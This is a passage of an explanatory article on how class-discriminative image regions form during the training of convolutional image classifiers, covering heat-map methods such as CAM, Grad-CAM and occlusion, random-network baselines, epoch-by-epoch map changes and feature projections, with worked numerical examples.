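# How class-discriminative image regions emerge during the training of deep networks

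## What a class-discriminative region is and how it is located

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "bus". Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the output of the layer below and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. Training starts from random filter weights and gradually adjusts them until the scores agree with the labels people have given a large collection of images. One pass through the collection is an epoch. A training run may last dozens of epochs, and researchers often save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals.

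The labels name what is in a picture but not where it is. Yet a trained network's scores depend much more on some parts of the picture than on others. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) mapped these parts for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The maps highlighted the animal's head for the classes "briard" (a breed of dog) and "hen", the plates for "barbell", and the bell for "bell cote", although nobody had marked these parts for the network.

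A class-discriminative region is a part of an image whose features, as the network represents them, favour one class over the others. A cat's head is usually such a region, while the wall behind the cat usually is not. The pixels of the head stay the same throughout training, but the network's representation of them changes, so the head can be discriminative at one checkpoint and not at another. How this change comes about depends partly on when the network forms discriminative features and partly on what it builds them from, which raises the question of whether it must first build features that do not separate the classes.

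### One photograph, layer by layer

Suppose a photograph of a cat in front of a wall goes into the network that *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) studies. The first layer applies each of its 96 filters at 55 × 55 positions. The responses of one filter form a feature map, a grid of numbers called activations, and each feature map is one channel of the layer's output. Four convolutional layers further up, the grid has shrunk to 13 × 13 positions, but each position now has 256 activations, one per channel, instead of 96.

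The same block of numbers can also be read by position. The values at one position across all channels form a regional feature, a vector that describes one patch of the image. *Visualizing the Emergence of Intermediate Visual Patterns in DNNs* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2021) uses this definition, so a layer with K channels and H × W positions yields HW regional features of K numbers each. In the example, that makes 169 vectors of 256 numbers, some for the cat's head and some for the wall. In the paper's illustration, which also uses a cat's head and a wall, the head's regional feature supports the class "cat" and the wall's supports no particular class.

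The area of the image that can influence a position is its receptive field. It grows with depth because each layer gathers from several positions of the layer below. The architecture sets an upper limit on its size, but the area that actually affects the position is smaller. In the same scene study, Zhou and colleagues measured this area by covering about 5,000 different places in an image with random patches of 11 × 11 pixels and noting which patches changed a unit's activation. After the last pooling layer, the theoretical receptive field was 195 pixels wide and the measured one about 72.

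*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains why a unit's effective receptive field is smaller than its theoretical one. Pixels near the centre of the field can reach the unit along many paths through the layers, while pixels at the edge have very few, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, n, but the effective field grows only in proportion to √n.

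They also found that the effective receptive field grows as the network learns, which makes it harder to follow a region through training. In a network for labelling street scenes, it grew from about 100 pixels across before training to almost 150 at the end, out of a possible 505. The same position in the same layer therefore responds to more of the photograph at a late checkpoint than at an early one, so part of a feature's apparent gain in discriminative power may just come from covering more of the object.

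### From activations to a heat map

The network still has to turn its grid of vectors into one score per class. In the simplest design it averages each channel over all positions (global average pooling), multiplies each average by a weight that belongs to the class, and adds up the products. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the order of these sums does not matter. If the weights go on before the averaging instead of after it, the result is a class activation map (CAM), a heat map of how much each position adds to the score of one class:

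Mᶜ(x, y) = Σₖ wₖᶜ · fₖ(x, y)

Here fₖ(x, y) is the activation of channel k at position (x, y), wₖᶜ is the weight of channel k for class c, and the sum runs over the channels. The average of the map over all positions is exactly the class score, if one leaves out any constant bias term. (Zhou and colleagues write a sum over positions where others write an average, which only rescales the map.)

For example, suppose a grid has 2 × 2 positions and two channels, where channel 1 responds to pointed ears and channel 2 to fur. The image shows a cat with its head at the top left and its body at the bottom left, and the right half is wall. The weights for "cat" are 2 for ears and 1 for fur, and the weights for "dog" are −1 for ears and 1 for fur.

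| Position | Ears | Fur | Cat map | Dog map | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (head) | 4 | 1 | 2·4 + 1·1 = 9 | −1·4 + 1·1 = −3 | 12 |
| Bottom left (body) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Top right (wall) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right (wall) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The bottom row holds the class scores, 3 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", and softmax turns them into a probability of about 95 per cent for "cat".

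To compare such a map with the photograph, Zhou and colleagues enlarged the map to the size of the image, kept the area above 20 per cent of the map's maximum, and drew a box around the largest connected piece. The map's localisation accuracy is how well that box matches the one people drew around the object. This measure is convenient, but it compares the map with the whole object, which can differ from the discriminative region. If the network needs only the head to tell a cat from a dog, a correct map of the discriminative region will score poorly because the human box surrounds the whole cat.

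### Support for a class is not yet discrimination

In the table, the cat's body adds 3 to the score for "cat" and 3 to the score for "dog", so it supports "cat" but does not discriminate between the two. This is visible only in the last column, not in the cat map alone.

A single-class map can also change when the predictions do not. If we add 4 to the fur weight of both classes, both scores rise by 4. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probability of "cat" stays at 95 per cent. But the cat map now has 13 at the head and 15 at the body, so its hottest point has moved from the head to the body. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) gives the general argument for the case where a constant is added to one channel's weights in every class. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) goes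 further and shows that any pattern can be added to the maps of all classes without changing the probabilities. Its remedy is to subtract one class's map from another's. The cat-minus-dog column is still 12 at the head and 0 everywhere else after the change of weights, and the paper proves that a position with a difference of zero against every rival class has no influence on the prediction. A single-class heat map that changes between two training checkpoints may therefore reflect no change in what decides the class.

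Zhou and colleagues gave one encouraging example of maps that separate classes. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested this separation systematically in *CASE*. They drew maps for the two classes that a network ranked highest for each image and measured how far the hottest 5 per cent of pixels overlapped. Across four architectures and two collections of images, most of the five CAM-type methods they tested gave nearly the same map for both classes, sometimes even when the classes were largely unrelated.

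A discriminative region also does not have to lie on the object. Setpal and Liu trained a network on photographs in which waterbirds appear by water and landbirds on land. The background accounted for 46 per cent of the prediction score on average, and accuracy fell from 98 to 41 per cent on images of birds in the wrong surroundings. The water was discriminative even though it was a spurious cue, a feature that occurs with the class in the training images but does not define it.

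### Gradients and grey squares

CAM works only if a single set of class weights connects the averaged channels to the scores. Many networks have several more layers in between, so they have no such weights. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) instead uses the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when one activation changes slightly. It computes the gradient at every position of a channel and uses the average as that channel's weight. In the 2 × 2 example, the gradient of the cat score is 2/4 at every position of the ear channel and 1/4 at every position of the fur channel, so the Grad-CAM map is the CAM divided by four. The two methods agree up to a constant factor on every network where CAM is possible.

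Grad-CAM then sets all negative values to zero. This helps when drawing boxes, since the top-1 localisation error on ImageNet rose from about 60 to 75 per cent without it. But it also removes the −3 at the head from the dog map and leaves only the body, so the map no longer shows the deciding fact, that the head counts against "dog". Selvaraju and colleagues also found that the maps became steadily worse at localising a cat when they computed them from lower layers, where receptive fields are small and features are local.

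An occlusion test differs from both because it changes the photograph and leaves the inside of the network alone. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian dog, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball remained visible, the network classified the image as "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the highest convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the class score was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong activation is therefore poor evidence that the classification depends on that feature.

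Occlusion is the most direct of the three tests because it measures how the score changes when a region is removed. It is slow, since the network must be run again for each position of the square, and it requires some arbitrary choices. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists the size of the patch, what to put in its place, and whether to track confidence in the predicted class or the true one, all of which can alter the result. The methods also do not agree closely. Over 2,510 images, Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation with occlusion maps of only 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.21 for CAM, where 1 would mean the same ordering of regions. Two studies of training that use different methods may therefore disagree partly because of the methods.

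### Two meanings of "early"

Researchers use "early" both for layers near the input and for the period soon after training starts. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) uses the word for training time in its title and for layers in its text ("early and intermediate layers"). "Low layers" and "early epochs" are less ambiguous terms.

Depth and training time are easy to confuse because they often go together. Zeiler and Fergus saw the features of low layers settle within a few epochs, while those of high layers developed only after 40 to 50. But how features differ between layers does not establish how they change during training. Li and colleagues examined the two separately. For one high layer, they plotted regional features at successive moments of training, and the features gradually became more discriminative. They also followed selected regions up through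 the layers and found them non-discriminative in low layers and discriminative in high ones. This second result describes a single pass of an image through the network and would hold even if all the layers had developed at the same time.

A finished network also may not show how its class selectivity developed during training. Class selectivity is how much more a unit responds to its preferred class than to the others. In the 2023 study of class-selective neurons, it rose steeply in low and middle layers in the first few epochs, fell in the next few, and then returned to a baseline. The low layers of the finished network were mostly generic, so looking at them alone would not have revealed the earlier rise.

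### Three meanings of "needed"

"The network needs non-discriminative features to build discriminative ones" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the non-discriminative features are present beforehand, either in a lower layer or at an earlier epoch. Observation can establish this, by saving checkpoints and measuring which features appear first. The measure has to give a different result on a network with untrained weights (the random-network baseline), or it has detected nothing that training produced. A feature that looks useless in a heat map may also still carry class information that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen features, can detect. But showing that a feature came first doesn't show that it contributed to later ones, because everything a network computes at epoch 5 comes before what it computes at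 epoch 50.

A stronger claim is that this architecture, trained by this method, needs the features. Testing this requires preventing the features from forming, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether discriminative regions still emerge. The 2023 study did this for class selectivity. Keeping selectivity from rising sharply in low and middle layers during the first epochs reduced training accuracy. This is evidence that selectivity is useful under one training method, but any such constraint also interferes with learning in general, and a good experiment needs a control for that. An occlusion test cannot replace this kind of experiment because it changes the image after training is over. The timing of the intervention also matters. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) cites experiments by Morcos, Leavitt and others as showing that class-selective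 neurons are not necessary and may even harm performance. Both findings can be true if selectivity helps in early epochs and is unnecessary later.

The strongest claim is that any network that solves the task must have such features. A single network that solves the task without them would refute this claim, but no number of training runs can prove it. A proof will depend on the task. Suppose that images of class A contain both a red dot and a blue dot, or neither, while images of class B contain exactly one of the two, and that all four combinations are equally common. Each dot then appears in half of the images of each class. A regional feature whose receptive field is too small to cover both dots cannot favour A or B, so every network with small filters in its low layers has to build its discriminative features out of non-discriminative ones. The argument does not apply to a network whose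 first-layer receptive fields cover the whole image, because one unit there can respond to the two dots together, and that response already favours A.

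## Heat maps followed from epoch to epoch

The most direct way to watch a discriminative region form is to save a checkpoint after every epoch and compare the heat maps they produce for the same photograph. Most people who have done this were looking for a way to locate objects without paying anyone to outline them. Their results are not obviously consistent. In some reports the hot area moves around the object, in some it shrinks to a small part of the object, and in some it fits the object best before the classifier has finished learning.

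Any such series starts with the map of a network that has learned nothing, and that map is not blank.

### Epoch zero

In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) tried to locate objects with a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, with random weights. For each photograph, they summed the activations across all 2,048 channels at each position of the last feature map, a 7 × 7 grid. They counted positions above the grid's average as object and the rest as background. A box drawn from this map was correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box was at least half of the total area covered by the two boxes. They also drew CAMs from the same network, and repeated both procedures with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes on ImageNet and on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

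| Method | ImageNet, untrained | ImageNet, trained | CUB-200, untrained | CUB-200, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations | 48.2 | 51.9 | 41.8 | 44.8 |
| CAM | 33.8 | 52.9 | 26.0 | 50.0 |
| Box around the whole image | 38.8 | 38.8 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

With the sum of activations, the random network locates the object in almost half of the ImageNet photographs, and complete training adds only 3.7 points. Some of the random network's accuracy is explained by the many photographs that contain one large object, since a box around the whole image is correct 38.8 per cent of the time. But the random network is more accurate than using that box, by 9 points on ImageNet and by 23 on the birds.

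How much a heat map seems to improve during training depends heavily on the kind of map. Between the untrained and the trained network, CAM gains 19 points on ImageNet, while the sum of activations gains fewer than 4. The untrained CAM does worse than the whole-image box there, because CAM multiplies each channel by a class weight and those weights are also random. Suppose four channels have the activations 3, 2, 4 and 1 on a cat and 1, 0, 1 and 0 on the wall. The plain sums are 10 and 2, so the cat stands out. With the random class weights +1, −1, −1 and +1, the cat gets 3 − 2 − 4 + 1 = −2 and the wall gets 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the wall is hotter.

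Cao and Wu's explanation is based on the tendency of backgrounds such as sky or a wall to have less texture than objects. Most convolutional networks pass each filter response through ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, and Cao and Wu conjecture that patches without texture are more likely to end up at zero as the layers accumulate. To test this, they replaced ReLU with a sigmoid, which squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell from 41.8 to 22.6 per cent on the birds, but only from 48.2 to 45.5 per cent on ImageNet. In a second test, they kept only the first of the network's five stages, and accuracy fell to 30.5 per cent on the birds and 41.3 per cent on ImageNet.

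The conjecture fits these results loosely. Softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU that never outputs an exact zero, did better than ReLU on both collections (51.0 per cent on ImageNet and 51.6 on the birds), so exact zeros cannot be essential. Cao and Wu note that the successful functions all suppress negative values and let positive ones grow without limit. Neither test varied the texture of the images.

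Later checkpoints must exceed the score of an untrained, random network with the same architecture, measured with the same kind of map. An untrained VGG-16, an older and shallower network, scored 40.8 per cent on ImageNet, barely above the whole-image box. An untrained vision transformer, which is not a convolutional network, scored 40.5 per cent, compared with 50.9 after training.

A network can also locate an object without discriminating between classes. The random network's sum is high over a cat and a dog for the same reason, so a good box at epoch zero marks where an object is but doesn't indicate its class. The region becomes discriminative later, possibly without the box moving.

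### Running training backwards

Heat maps can show how a network changes between checkpoints only if the method that produces them responds to the network's weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and redrawing the heat maps after each step. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that passes on only the positive parts of the gradient, still produced nearly the same maps after the higher layers were randomized.

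A heat-map method whose maps mostly reflect the edges in the photograph is useless for following training. Its maps would look stable from the first epoch to the last, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the network's discriminative regions had emerged early.

A method must pass the test, but it may still miss changes between epochs, because the weights at epochs 10 and 11 differ far less than trained weights differ from random ones. A map can also change considerably while the box around it stays the same. Cao and Wu's sum of activations loses very little localisation accuracy when all the weights are random, which shows that localisation accuracy alone can fail to capture nearly all the effects of training. A study of checkpoints therefore needs to compare the maps themselves as well as the score.

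### The hot area moves

The best-known report of heat maps moving during training is *Integral Object Mining via Online Attention Accumulation*, by Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2019). They trained a VGG-16 with a few added layers on 10,582 images from PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 classes of everyday objects. Because one image can contain several classes, the network made a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. The last layer had one channel per class, which was used directly as that class's heat map. This is equivalent to CAM. Training ran for 30,000 iterations of five images each, so the network went through the images about 14 times.

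The highlighted region kept shifting from one part of the object to another until the network converged. A part missing from the map at one stage often appeared in the map from another. Jiang and colleagues give two explanations.

Hard images may cause the network to change which patterns it relies on. A classifier needs patterns that work for every image of a class, and training on the images it still gets wrong can lead it to new ones. This is plausible because hard images have a much larger effect on the training updates. For a yes-or-no decision trained with cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient with respect to an image's class score equals the gap between the label and the predicted probability. A bird image with a predicted probability of 0.999 gives a gradient of 0.001, while one with a probability of 0.1 gives 0.9, as much as 900 of the easy images combined. If the easy images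 show the birds' heads and the hard one shows a bird with its head behind a branch, training on the hard image can shift the network towards using wings or feet.

The second explanation is that much of the shifting is noise from the order of the training images and has little to do with how the class develops. The most recent images influence the current weights most, so the map of any one photograph depends on which images the network processed just before.

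Jiang and colleagues did not run an experiment to separate these two causes, although one seems feasible. If order is the cause, maps saved only a few iterations apart should already differ, and they should move less once the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) drops to a tenth of its value, as it did here after 20,000 iterations. If hard images are the cause, the movement should follow the network's errors.

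### Adding up the maps

To make use of the shifting, Jiang and colleagues kept a running record for every image, which they call online attention accumulation. They first scaled each new map Aₜ so that its highest value was 1. Then, at each position, they kept the larger of the old record and the new map:

Mₜ = max(Mₜ₋₁, Aₜ)

Here is how this works for a cat whose hot area moves from head to body to tail over three epochs.

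| Position | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Running maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Body | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Tail | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| Wall | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.10 |

After three epochs the running maximum covers the whole cat, although no single map did. The average covers it too, but more faintly. But the maximum never decreases, so one bad epoch leaves the wall at 0.3 permanently. To limit such errors, Jiang and colleagues updated the maximum only when the correct class scored higher than every class absent from the image, which excludes many of the noisy maps from the first epochs.

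A second network learned to outline objects from training labels made from the accumulated maps. Its outlines, rather than the maps themselves, were scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between predicted and true outlines divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the classes. Labels made from ordinary CAMs gave 53.9 per cent, labels from averaged maps 57.0, and labels from the running maximum 58.6.

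The 3.1 points gained by averaging are better evidence of change than the example pictures, of which the paper prints only five series. If the maps had not changed, their average would have matched the last map and gained nothing. But averaging also helps when maps merely jitter around a fixed region, because it cancels the jitter. The remaining 1.6 points came from taking the maximum instead, a gain Jiang and colleagues attribute to averaging making the values too low. This gain is slightly stronger evidence of real movement, since a maximum doesn't cancel noise. However, taking the maximum always makes the map larger, and larger maps may simply suit a network that has to outline whole objects. The regions do change during training, but these figures do not measure how far they move or in how many images.

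### What scaling each map to 1 hides

Jiang and colleagues scaled every map to a maximum of 1 before comparing it with others. This is common practice because raw values differ so much between images, but it causes problems when following a network through training. An example is a grid of four positions, two of them wall, at three checkpoints of two imaginary training runs that begin in the same way.

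| | Epoch 2 | Epoch 20, run A | Epoch 20, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, raw | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Body, raw | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Each wall position, raw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class score (average) | 0.75 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.68 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Head, scaled | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Body, scaled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In run A, the evidence for "cat" grows tenfold and the network goes from low confidence to near certainty, while the scaled map stays the same. In run B, the body provides four times as much evidence at epoch 20 as at epoch 2, but its scaled value falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Anyone who keeps only the area above 0.3 will see the region shrink from the whole cat to the head and may report that the network stopped using the body.

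Scaling also distorts the first epochs. If the raw values at epoch 1 are 0.02 on the wall and 0.01 on the cat, the scaled map shows the wall at full brightness. Some of the erratic movement in early epochs may come from stretching tiny random differences to full range. Another common method subtracts the lowest value before scaling, which removes whatever all positions have in common. Raw values of 5, 4 and 4 then become 1, 0 and 0, so two positions with strong evidence look empty.

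Keeping the raw values, or dividing the maps from all checkpoints by the same number, solves this problem. But Setpal and Liu showed that a raw map for a single class can change while the predictions stay the same, so the difference between the raw maps for two classes is safer to follow.

### A map that narrows while the classifier stands still

*Learning a Weight Map for Weakly-Supervised Localization* (Shaharabany and Wolf, 2021) shows the clearest series of narrowing maps. After the first epoch, the map is a coarse mask over a bird. A few epochs later, it follows the bird's outline well. With further training, it shrinks until it covers only a few parts of the bird.

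This looks like a classifier discovering which parts it needs. But the classifier, a ResNet-18, had finished training before the series began, and Shaharabany and Wolf kept its weights fixed throughout. The network that changes is a second one, which takes a photograph and produces a weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel. If f is the classifier, g the map network and I the image, training minimises

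D(f(I), f(I ⊙ g(I))) + λR(g(I))

Here ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its weight. D measures how much masking the image changes the classifier's output, R grows with the total weight of the mask, and λ, which balances the two, was 1. The map network is thus trained to preserve the classification while keeping as little of the image as possible.

The map narrows because of the area term. Without that term, it spread over most of the image. For example, a mask over the whole bird might have a loss of 0.35, with 0.30 from its area and 0.05 from the remaining discrepancy. A mask over the head alone might have a loss of only 0.17, with 0.05 from area and 0.12 from discrepancy. Training will therefore move from the first mask to the second as soon as the map network can draw it.

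Shaharabany and Wolf wanted to find whole birds, so they needed to stop before the fragments appeared, but they had no human-drawn boxes with which to choose that point. Instead, they measured the share of the map's total weight that fell inside the box around its largest connected piece. This share is close to 1 while the bird is in one piece. If the map breaks into a head with a weight of 30 and a separate wing patch with a weight of 20, the box around the head holds 30 out of 50, or 0.6. They kept the epoch with the highest average share, and its boxes were correct for 82.85 per cent of the CUB images, against 56 per cent for CAM in their comparison.

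The series shows that the finished classifier often gives nearly the same output for a fragment of the bird as for the whole bird, but it doesn't show how a discriminative region forms. An occlusion test instead hides one region and keeps the rest. If the head and the wing are each enough to identify the species, hiding either one changes the output little, yet a mask may keep only one of them. It is also not entirely clear how the classifier treats masked images, since a bird's head on a black background is unlike anything in its training set.

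### Whether localisation peaks in early epochs

Many people who locate objects with classifiers believe that localisation peaks in early epochs and then declines while classification keeps improving. Some have attributed this claim to *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), which supports it only in part.

Choe and colleagues trained CAM and five later methods on three architectures and three collections of images. From each training run they kept the checkpoint that located objects best on a small held-out set. An appendix states that in many cases this checkpoint came from an early epoch, before the classifier had learned enough. One consequence is visible in their figures for the birds. With a VGG network, the chosen CAM checkpoint drew a correct box for 71.1 per cent of the images but named the species in only 26.8 per cent. (They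 had also picked the learning rate for localisation, so timing may not be the only reason.)

The common belief comes from that passage. But in a note added after the paper was accepted, Choe and colleagues write that localisation fluctuates so much in early epochs that the peak there is noise, and they advise others to use the final checkpoint. They also describe learning curves in which performance rises with training in most cases, with two exceptions: one of the later methods on CUB, and plain CAM on OpenImages, a collection of 100 classes with outlined objects.

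The statements are compatible, because the highest value in a noisy series does not reliably indicate the series' average. Suppose localisation accuracy is 55, 66, 58 and 61 in the first four epochs, and 62, 63, 62 and 63 in the last four. The best checkpoint comes from the second epoch, at 66, but average accuracy still rises from 60 in the early epochs to 62.5 in the late ones.

A comparison within the paper supports this. Choe and colleagues later evaluated the last checkpoint of every run, using the same measure as before on OpenImages, which rates how well a map ranks object pixels above background pixels. Plain CAM averaged 59.1 with the selected checkpoints and 60.0 with the last ones. Choosing the peak on a few held-out images therefore brought no advantage on the test images, even on OpenImages, where CAM supposedly peaks early.

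Noise matters more because trained networks score only modestly above a simple baseline. A blurred spot in the middle of every picture, which needs no network, scores 52.5 per cent on ImageNet by the box measure, while trained CAM scores between 61 and 65. A swing of a few points between epochs is therefore a large part of the 8.5 to 12.5 points that CAM gains over the baseline.

Choe and colleagues make an argument that could explain why localisation sometimes declines, although they don't apply it to the learning curves. A perfect classifier of patches would give each patch the true probability that the image shows a duck. A patch with a duck's head might get 0.95, water 0.7, because ducks are nearly always photographed on water, and feet 0.5, because many other birds have feet. No threshold separates the duck from its surroundings, since one at 0.6 includes the water and leaves out the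 feet, and one at 0.4 includes both. They prove that this happens whenever some background cue is more strongly tied to the class than some part of the object. A network that gets closer to the true probabilities may therefore draw worse boxes, because it has learned to associate water with ducks. On this account, localisation declines because the network picks up a spurious cue, while the discriminative region more accurately reflects what separates the classes.

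These runs also started from networks already trained on ImageNet, not from random weights. Choe and colleagues trained them for 10 more epochs on ImageNet and OpenImages and 50 on the birds, so their "early epochs" are early only in this second round of training. The low layers already had useful filters when this round began, and the learning rate for the high layers was ten times that for the rest. Even if real, an early peak under these conditions would be weak evidence about the order in which a network learns from random weights.

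### Tissue under the microscope

The difference between classification and localisation performance is clearer in histology, where images show stained slices of tissue and the region of interest is often a tumour. Rony, Belharbi and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Weakly-Supervised Learning Methods for Classification and Localization in Histology Images*, compared methods on four collections of breast and colon tissue. Several networks classified the images very accurately, but locating the cancerous regions remained difficult.

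Guichemerre, Belharbi and colleagues (2025), in *PixelCAM*, call the difficulty asynchronous convergence and describe it as well known. Classification and localisation peak at different times, so the checkpoint that localises best often classifies poorly. Some of their own results seem to fit this pattern. On GlaS, a collection of colon tissue images, one network chosen for its localisation scored 70.0 on locating the glands but correctly classified only 53.8 per cent of the test images as benign or malignant, barely above chance. On CAMELYON16, a larger collection of breast-cancer metastases, another reached 63.4 per cent in classification, while three networks with other heat-map methods reached 83 to 85 per cent.

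Noise is an even greater concern here than in Choe and colleagues' study. Guichemerre and colleagues picked the best checkpoint for localisation using three outlined images per class on GlaS (six in all) and six per class on CAMELYON16 (twelve in all). With so few images, an atypical early checkpoint can easily score best.

There may also be a real difference between tissue and photographs. If Cao and Wu are right about texture, even random filters respond more to a bird than to the sky behind it, so a network has some information about where the bird is before training. A tumour lies among other tissue with much the same texture, so an untrained network would have little such information and could localise the tumour only after learning what the disease looks like.

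PixelCAM is meant to make the two abilities develop together. It adds a second, very small classifier to the network (4,098 weights on a ResNet-50 with more than 23 million), which labels each regional feature as foreground or background. Its training labels come from the heat maps of a previously trained network. At every step, the method draws a new random sample of positions, taking hot ones mostly as foreground and cold ones mostly as background. Both classifiers share the layers below and learn at the same time.

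| Heat-map method, CAMELYON16 | Localisation alone | Localisation with PixelCAM | Classification alone | Classification with PixelCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMIL | 71.3 | 75.7 | 85.0 | 88.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 49.1 | 64.1 | 63.4 | 85.1 |
| LayerCAM | 33.2 | 66.2 | 84.8 | 89.1 |

Both scores rise for all three methods, so a network can localise well without classifying worse. It is less clear whether better timing is the cause, because the scores come from selected checkpoints, and giving a network the foreground positions should help localisation whether or not timing was the original obstacle.

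On GlaS, these three methods, using a ResNet-50, already classified all 80 test images correctly without PixelCAM, and their localisation scores lay between 75.1 and 79.9. With PixelCAM, classification stayed at 100 per cent and localisation rose to between 83.6 and 86.6. A region can therefore keep changing considerably after classification accuracy has reached its maximum.

### Gates that belong to the network

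The maps described so far are computed from a network and have no effect on its behaviour. Schlemper, Oktay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Gated Networks*, built a map into the network itself. Their attention gate multiplies each regional feature xᵢ by a coefficient αᵢ between 0 and 1, so positions with coefficients near 0 have almost no influence on later layers. They trained networks with these gates from scratch to recognise standard views in fetal ultrasound and to outline organs in CT scans.

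The gate first computes a number qᵢ for each position:

qᵢ = ψᵀσ₁(Wₓᵀxᵢ + W_gᵀg + b) + b_ψ

Here g is a feature from a higher layer, which carries information about a wider area. The matrices Wₓ and W_g, the vector ψ and the constants b and b_ψ are learned, and σ₁ is a function such as ReLU. A second function then turns qᵢ into αᵢ. It can be a sigmoid, applied to each position separately, or a softmax over positions, which makes the coefficients sum to 1.

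These equations imply that a gate with small random weights starts out nearly uniform. Every qᵢ is close to 0, so a sigmoid gives about 0.5 everywhere, and a softmax on a 7 × 7 grid gives about 1/49, or 0.02. In the trained networks, the coefficients consistently highlight particular anatomical structures from one scan to the next.

The second function affects how the focus appears during training. If q rises from 0 to 4 at one position and stays at 0 at the other 48, a sigmoid raises the value at that position from 0.5 to 0.98 and leaves the others at 0.5. A softmax raises it from 0.02 to 0.53 and lowers each of the others from 0.02 to 0.01, although q has not changed there. A softmax gate therefore appears to suppress the background even when it has only learned to favour the object.

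Gates also influence what the network learns next, which a CAM cannot do. During training, the correction that reaches a regional feature through the gate is multiplied by the same αᵢ. A position with a coefficient of 0.01 receives a hundredth of the correction, so its features improve slowly and its coefficient tends to stay low. This feedback could keep the gate focused on the regions it weighted most heavily early in training, whereas the hot area of an ordinary classifier can move freely.

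The coefficients may not start out uniform, however. With larger initial weights, they would also reflect the differences between object and background that Cao and Wu found in untrained networks, so a gate needs its own random-network baseline. The simplest gate also has only one coefficient per position, shared by all classes. A high value shows that the position matters to the output, but not which class it favours.

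### Why the patterns differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the training loss. Training a classifier on image labels doesn't require its map to cover a whole object. Once a cat's head alone brings the probability of "cat" to 0.999, the gradient on the cat score has a magnitude of only 0.001, so the image barely changes the network's response to the body. The map stays partial, but it keeps changing while other images of the class are still misclassified. Shaharabany and Wolf's area penalty doesn't fade when the classification is right, so their map keeps shrinking. PixelCAM's extra loss works in the opposite direction because it continues to correct foreground positions after the image-label loss has little effect.

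The starting weights also affect how the maps develop. A network trained from random weights has to learn its features and class weights together, and its first CAMs are close to meaningless. A network pretrained on ImageNet already has features at the first epoch and mainly has to adapt its top layers, so a map can fit the object almost at once and then change little except to fluctuate or get worse. The choice of classes may add to this. Choe and colleagues suspect that networks trained on CUB use only parts of the bird because every image contains a bird, so the bird as a whole doesn't help distinguish the classes.

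Comparing the published series can't separate these influences, because the studies differ in nearly all of them. Separating them would require a single training run from random weights, with the sum of activations, the raw CAM and the difference between two classes' CAMs drawn at every checkpoint, including epoch zero. If the hot area moved in the CAM but not in the class difference, the movement would have no bearing on what the network uses to tell the two classes apart.

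## Regional features projected and counted during training

A class activation map reduces each regional feature to one number per class. To study the features themselves, in low layers as well as high ones, Li and colleagues projected every regional feature into a three-dimensional space in which each class has its own direction. They then counted the regions whose features pointed clearly towards some class. These counts rise during training. They also claim that the network uses non-discriminative patterns in low layers to construct discriminative ones in high layers. What we can conclude from the counts depends on how the projection works.

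### Direction stands for class, length for importance

In an ordinary classifier, a class's score depends on the angle between the feature vector and the class's weight vector, and on the lengths of both vectors. Li and colleagues separate the effects of angle and length, so that a projected feature's direction represents the class it supports and its length represents its importance.

To turn directions into probabilities, they use the von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. It has a mean direction μ and a concentration κ, and the density at a feature f is

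p(f | μ, κ) = C(κ) · exp[κ · cos(μ, f)]

Here cos(μ, f) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and C(κ) makes the total probability one. If κ is 0, all directions are equally likely. The larger κ is, the more tightly the features cluster around μ.

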